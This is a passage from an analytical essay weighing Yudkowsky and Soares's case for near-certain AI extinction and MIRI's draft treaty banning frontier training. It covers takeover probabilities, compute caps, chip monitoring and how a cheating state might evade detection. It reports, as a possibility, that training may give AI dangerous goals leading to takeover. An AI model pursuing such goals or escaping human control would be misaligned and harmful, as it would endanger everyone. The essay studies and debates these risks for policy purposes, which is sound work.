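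Defenders of high estimates reply that the steps are correlated. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of five steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if alignment is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30%, compared with about 3% if the steps were independent.

The blogger's percentages are supposed to take this into account, but they suspiciously give better methods the same 70% as ordinary training. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than it looked, and better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering that 70% and the 60% for a timely shutdown to 40% each would triple the result to 7.8%. However, correlation can't produce near-certainty by itself, because the chance of all five things happening can't exceed the chance of the least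 likely one. Someone who gives ordinary training a 30% chance of producing a dangerous AI can't get a result above 30%, however strong the correlation.

Yudkowsky also objects to splitting an outcome into stages at all, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single stage a probability above 90% or so, and multiplying those probabilities gives a smaller result the more stages they list. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has passed the first few stages is plainly stronger than people thought and more likely to pass the rest.

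The same arithmetic can also support the book's conclusion. Perhaps humanity survives only if developers instill a good goal, the goal stays good as the AI grows more capable, they recognize any failure in time, they resist pressure to continue, and every rival does the same. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of disaster is about 97%. Which calculation is appropriate depends on what would happen without any special effort, which multiplying probabilities can't determine.

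The case for near-certainty depends mostly on which goals training gives an AI. The argument about ambiguous ratings and the experiments of 2026 make dangerous goals a serious possibility, but they fall well short of supporting 99% confidence. The book's argument may also contain a mistake nobody has noticed. Someone might give it an 80% chance of being sound, and put the chance of extinction at 99% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate of extinction should then be 81%, and they would need to be about 96% sure the argument is sound to reach 95%.

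Doubt raises very low estimates too. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1%, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the right figure is 30%, should raise their estimate to about 4%.

### What other people's numbers measure

Most published estimates are lower than Yudkowsky's, but many concern a different event. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it would take over, and a 50% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. That person could truthfully give any of these figures:

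- 50% for a takeover if someone builds it
- 25% for extinction if someone builds it
- 30% for a takeover within ten years
- 15% for extinction within ten years

Evan Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with Soares's, because both cover the next decade. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally thought "it is >10% within the next decade". Soares's figure for the same period is more than 50%.

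Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given several estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes him as calling a "10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" a reasonable number to give governments, and as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50% in April 2024, with no time frame. According to Axios, he more recently said 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

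In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, misaligned AI will make normal life impossible, whether by killing people, by enslaving them or through side effects such as a major war. The 20% includes outcomes that people could survive, so his figure for extinction within a year must be lower. Wennerberg (2026) quotes his full sentence in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, credits the same words to Christiano, but Wennerberg had attributed them to Shlegeris five days earlier.

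Christiano did say, in a lecture that Wilkins also quotes, that building AI as quickly as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". That estimate applies only if AI is built that quickly, and a takeover need not kill everyone. In Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. This estimate is closer to the book's subject than his one-year forecasts, but it is still far from certainty.

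A 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Shariatmadari cites, found a median estimate of 5% for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction". Among those who had thought about the question a lot, the median was 9%. Both figures include outcomes other than extinction, so they aren't estimates of extinction alone.

None of these people has a method that others have shown to work, so averaging their estimates would not produce a reliable one. A 10% chance of extinction means odds of 1 to 9, while Yudkowsky's 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1. To move from the first to the second, a person would need evidence about 1,800 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Experts who have known Yudkowsky's arguments for years and remain near 10% evidently find them far weaker than that.

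### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's old forecast that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010" matters mainly as evidence of how far to trust his confidence. A forecaster whose 99% claims come true only half the time is 50 times as likely to be wrong on any one of them as a forecaster whose 99% claims come true 99% of the time. Shariatmadari doesn't report what probability Yudkowsky gave the forecast, so this comparison may be too harsh. Still, the miss is a good reason to treat his 99.5% as a lower probability.

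It can't show how much less, and it doesn't refute the book's argument, which doesn't depend on nanotechnology arriving by a particular year. By the book's own distinction, the old forecast was a hard call because it named a date, which the new claim doesn't do. Yudkowsky may have learned from the mistake, but without a date, a second mistake is harder to detect.

Other forecasters have made large mistakes about AI too. The blogger notes that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting ordinary events, usually put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, but that they also hugely underestimated AI's progress. Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano about AI and mathematics, but he was wrong about how quickly AI would pass from village idiot to Einstein. These results all concern how capable AI would become and when, and nobody has a track record of predicting what a superintelligence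 would want.

The blogger also points out that people have often predicted human extinction and have always been wrong. That is a reason to be wary of plausible stories about the end of the world. But it is weaker evidence than failed predictions usually are, because nobody would be alive to observe a correct one.

### Does it matter whether the risk is 10% or 95%?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes a case for stopping that doesn't require near-certainty. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but claims no precision for the figure. Irving argues that several basic disagreements about AI will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so people have to act without resolving them and should pause now.

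A rough calculation shows when the exact number would change the decision. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, and a ten-year delay would halve the risk that it kills all 8.3 billion people alive. The delay would then cost about 200 million lives. It would save, on average:

- 3.9 billion lives if the risk is 95%
- 415 million if it is 10%
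- 108 million if it is 2.6%

On these invented assumptions, delay is worthwhile if the risk is above about 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore make the same choice as someone who puts it at 95%, but the blogger, who puts it at 2.6%, might not. The threshold would be much lower if we counted future generations, and higher if we assumed that delay reduced the risk only slightly.

The gap between a 10% and a 95% chance of extinction matters more when stopping AI is itself dangerous. A policy that removed the AI risk entirely but had a 20% chance of causing an equally bad disaster would be well worth adopting if the AI risk were 95%, but would double the danger if it were 10%.

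Near-certainty may also affect what else people try. The blogger, who considers alignment research hugely important, worries that readers who expect to die will conclude that everything except a ban is futile. But the value of research depends on how far it can lower the risk, not on how high the risk is. Research that cuts a risk from 95% to 85% saves as many lives, on average, as research that cuts it from 10% to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that research can achieve much in the time available. That doubt explains their advice better than the 99.5% figure does, and it is their biggest disagreement with MacAskill, who wants to try many measures that each help a little.

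## The international ban on frontier training

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to end frontier training everywhere, rather than adopt the many partial measures MacAskill favors. They think anything short of a worldwide ban leaves somebody free to build a superintelligence, and they argue that one builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone.

### Why lesser measures don't satisfy the authors

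If one country stops frontier training, its rivals keep going. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a rough estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time a rival would need to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

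A company that stops voluntarily has the same problem. In a passage that the newsletter Transformer quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A climber who cared only about average winnings would step up unless the chance of an explosion was above 80%, since a 20% chance of five times the money is worth as much as the money in hand. A climber who also wants to live gains little by stopping alone, because the explosion kills the people lower down too. Critics who expect warning shots would answer that the climbers will see signs of danger before anyone reaches the top rung.

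Governments could instead ban private projects and build superintelligence together, with no rival to hurry them. The supplement's *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* replies that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. It adds that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else to give it time. Supporters of a joint project therefore need most of the same treaty. Scher and colleagues include a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, so they disagree with those supporters mainly about when the project should start.

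They also doubt that better defenses would be enough to protect society. People may eventually be able to secure every important computer system, but AI could learn to attack those systems first. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to defend against.

### What the book asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an international authority monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips. They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. As a last resort, countries would enforce these rules by bombing data centers.

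Monitoring would start at eight chips. A company could still own thousands if it kept them in a monitored facility and didn't use them for prohibited training. MIRI measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. Eight would cost about $240,000, so few individuals would reach the threshold.

The supplement's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the limit at 16 chips. A footnote describes this as twice the book's figure but "likely still safe for some time yet". Both numbers are cautious guesses, because nobody knows how to calculate how many chips would be dangerous.

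Transformer's reviewer calls the book's remedies draconian and objects to the talk of bombing, since military force implicitly backs every international agreement. The reviewer also thinks the book spends too little time explaining why governments should choose these particular measures. That criticism is fair of the printed book, but MIRI's longer drafts explain the measures in detail.

### The draft agreement

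MIRI has published two versions of the treaty, one in the book's supplement and one in the paper by Scher and colleagues, which followed in November 2025. In both, every member promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the limits apply to the amount of computation:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
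- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers have to report the run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Existing models have a separate limit because developers have already published the weights of many powerful ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A treaty cannot recall published weights, but it can limit how much people improve those models.

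These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times the permitted training compute, and Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much as permitted. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

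To enforce a limit on computation, inspectors have to find the chips. Each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements would then show what the chips were doing, and the monitoring body could rerun a declared job to check the declaration. It could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so chips on slow cables could answer users' questions but couldn't do much training.

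New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, in the supplement, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Taiwan has difficulty signing treaties because its status is disputed, so MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

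If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. They could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on particular facilities, but they would have to announce their targets and what would make them stop, and they could not annex territory. A member could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters, but it could still be targeted afterward.

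The two versions differ mainly in who is in charge and how much research they restrict:

| | The supplement's draft | The later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, each with a veto; others may join later |
| Approval of a monitored run | No answer within 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site both have to approve in writing |
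| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Needs a majority of the council | Needs the whole council to agree |
| Restricted research | Anything that makes frontier AI more capable or efficient, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Work that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Monitoring of researchers | Their jobs and whereabouts | Their jobs |

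MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the later version, explains that the United States and China have the central role because they lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. This is more realistic than giving each of 15 countries an equal vote, but because both countries have to agree to a short-notice inspection, either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

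### What the limits allow

An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice, a training run might get about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Eight of these chips would do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the time they would need is:

to reach 10²² FLOP: 10²² / (3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 100 times as long, or about ten years

Someone with eight unmonitored chips could therefore enter the monitored range in just over a month, but would need a decade to reach the prohibited range. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored range and two years to reach the prohibited one, a run they call "somewhat impractical". Their times are shorter because they assume twice as many chips, faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed.

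Training a model with about 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times the compute the cap allows and would take eight H100s about a thousand years. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The cap limits computation, though, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who obeyed the cap could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in:

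ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

Better algorithms would undermine the limit on chips too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so governments would soon have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

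This is why the draft also restricts research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Even an imperfect ban would be useful. If it slowed the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, closing a hundredfold gap would take about eleven years instead of 2.6.

Restrictions on research are also the hardest part of the ban to verify and the most intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach without anyone noticing.

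MIRI's closest US legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Events in 2026 have created a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement around the AI of August 2025, when it seemed that running existing models could not advance AI research much. They warn that once it can, governments will have to control how existing models are used as well as the training of new ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. The draft lets companies keep running old models, so a 2027 version would need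 much closer supervision of how they are used.

### Could a country cheat?

The most direct objection concerns China. In an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American companies to mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They compare this to how Germany carried out the Treaty of Versailles.

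MIRI answers that the agreement doesn't depend on either government's word. Foreign inspectors would work inside the data centers, members would promise not to interfere with one another's spy satellites, and whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. The Versailles example also shows that inspections are of little use if nobody is willing to act on them. Allied inspectors checked on German disarmament until 1927, but the Allies didn't stop Germany when it later rearmed openly.

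Whether a secret project would succeed depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Using the same speed per chip as before, a cheater would need:

- about 29,000 H100s to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days
- about 8,000 to do it in a year
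- about 290, costing under $9 million, to do 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days

Hiding the electricity use would be hard. The supplement estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel inside a mountain would need about one tank truck of fuel every day. The authors are confident that countries could detect every relevant data center, but explicitly on the condition that a cutting-edge model needs more than 100,000 chips. If Kaplan's figures are typical, a patient government with algorithms as good as Anthropic's could train a model like those of 2026 with fewer than 10,000. That would make detection harder than it seemed in 2025, though a secret project might still fail, because building a superintelligence would probably take many more experiments than training one such model.

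Yudkowsky and Soares expect few countries to defy a ban. In the supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that any country that understood the danger would want to join, because its leaders would fear for their own lives. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. But North Korea did build them, and the danger of superintelligence lies in building it. MIRI's notes list four countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but even one such failure would be too many under a ban on superintelligence.

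The argument about self-interest also assumes that leaders share the authors' near-certainty. A ruler who saw a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of dominating the world might take the gamble.

### Power and lost benefits

Some people worry more about the governments enforcing the ban than about cheats. In the supplement's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the agreement, but they think the current course is worse. If a company did build an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

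The comparison with existing regulation works well for data centers, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Tracking researchers' whereabouts and punishing them for publishing is closer to wartime secrecy than to ordinary safety rules, so the comparison is weaker there. The later paper drops the tracking, which was one of the most objectionable parts.

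The ban would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI and cause losses for industry and financial markets, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Companies could keep running existing models, and the exemptions the draft allows for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars would preserve much of the value of specialized AI. But nobody could legally train a more capable successor to a general-purpose model such as Claude. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for the halt to last decades, so the loss could be very large if alignment turns out to be easier than they think.

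### The risk of war

The draft asks members not to treat a justified attack under the treaty as a provocation. A country that never signed has made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons. In an emergency, a single member could also decide that its evidence was good enough and strike first, and the council would review the attack only afterward. Mistaken intelligence is a realistic danger, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have.

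MIRI replies that governments may attack one another's data centers with or without a treaty once they realize how dangerous superintelligence is. The treaty would give them other options first, including inspections and a dispute process in which a member has to answer an accusation within five days. This is a good argument if the governments already believe superintelligence would kill them, but if they don't, the treaty adds a possible cause of war.

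### When the ban ends

MacAskill thinks a ban could do harm if it ended too soon. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his argument that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up. If development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, there would be more competitors.

If the ban ended suddenly, AI's abilities could also jump suddenly. The draft lets factories keep making AI chips for permitted uses. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the old cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in about a month. Developers would then skip many of the intermediate models that supporters of gradual development hope to learn from.

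The draft contains some protection against this. The council could limit chip production, and a country that left would have to give up its large clusters during its year's notice. Small countries might comply, but if the United States or China withdrew, it is hard to see who would make either country hand over its chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that monitoring can't last forever. In the supplement's *Chapter 13*, they suggest that making humans smarter could help people solve alignment in the meantime. Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.

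That condition fits badly with the book's argument that humanity gets only one try, because researchers working under the cap could build their record only on fairly weak models. A better theory might make it possible to apply those results to a superintelligence, but MIRI hasn't specified what evidence would be enough.

### A conditional pause or agreed limits

Governments could instead agree now to pause later if AI reached a specified warning sign. Such a conditional pause would impose few burdens at first, and people who disagree about the risk could all support it. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They also argue that governments have to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because afterward they would need to control every copy. Anthropic and METR disagreed over whether the company had crossed its own warning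 threshold, which supports the first objection and suggests that a conditional pause would need triggers that outsiders could check, such as the size of a training run.

The early steps toward a ban and a conditional pause are much the same. In MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China would first each track AI chips and research at home and promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then notify each other of major training runs and later test inspection methods together. The supplement recommends tracking chips even for governments that aren't yet convinced of the danger, since this keeps a halt possible. MacAskill also supports monitoring computing power, so he, Yudkowsky and Soares could work together on much of this.

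On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in steps, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggest using Pachocki's measure, how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

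This yardstick has one clear advantage over a cap on FLOP because it measures the finished model, so more efficient algorithms don't weaken it. A developer who learned to train six times as efficiently would reach the limit sooner, whereas under MIRI's cap the same developer could legally build a better model. But inspectors can count chips before a run begins, while testing a model requires access to it and some assurance that its makers haven't prepared it for the test. Kaplan's objection that the measure ignores reinforcement learning is also serious. MIRI's cap counts all training, including reinforcement learning.

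The larger difference is how far each plan would let AI advance. Altman and Brockman would let it go beyond human ability in stages, whereas MIRI would prohibit training even models like DeepSeek-V3. Altman and Brockman's plan also requires someone to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands AI well enough to do that. Companies that hadn't joined the agreement could ignore it, so it would still need government backing to stop everyone.

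### The politics up to December 2026

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures, according to the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper. Support for a ban on superintelligence therefore extends well beyond MIRI, but the signers didn't endorse a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, restrictions on research or attacks on data centers.

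Members of Congress have also begun to mention superintelligence, and according to the book's supplement, a growing number of elected officials recognize the threat. Recognizing it is a much smaller step than voting for a treaty, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026. On October 4 he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). MIRI's plan can't work without the United States, but its treaty would cap training, track chips and restrict research,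 which is a very robust form of regulation.

China may be more willing to negotiate. Dodge and Hochberg describe it as having a strong preference for international arms control on AI, though they regard this as a trap. But a general preference for arms control doesn't mean China would let American inspectors into its data centers.

MacAskill considers the ban extremely unlikely and worries that campaigning for it hinders other work. He describes a conversation with someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and was annoyed to keep hearing what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill suspects that an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME was largely responsible. This is a single anecdote, and the campaign may have won over other donors. One commenter asked in reply how MacAskill's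 smaller measures would ever add up to a delay of several decades.

MIRI's staff reply that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a surge of public concern suddenly changes that. The alarming break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to change its procedures, but by early December it had not led the US government to support a ban.
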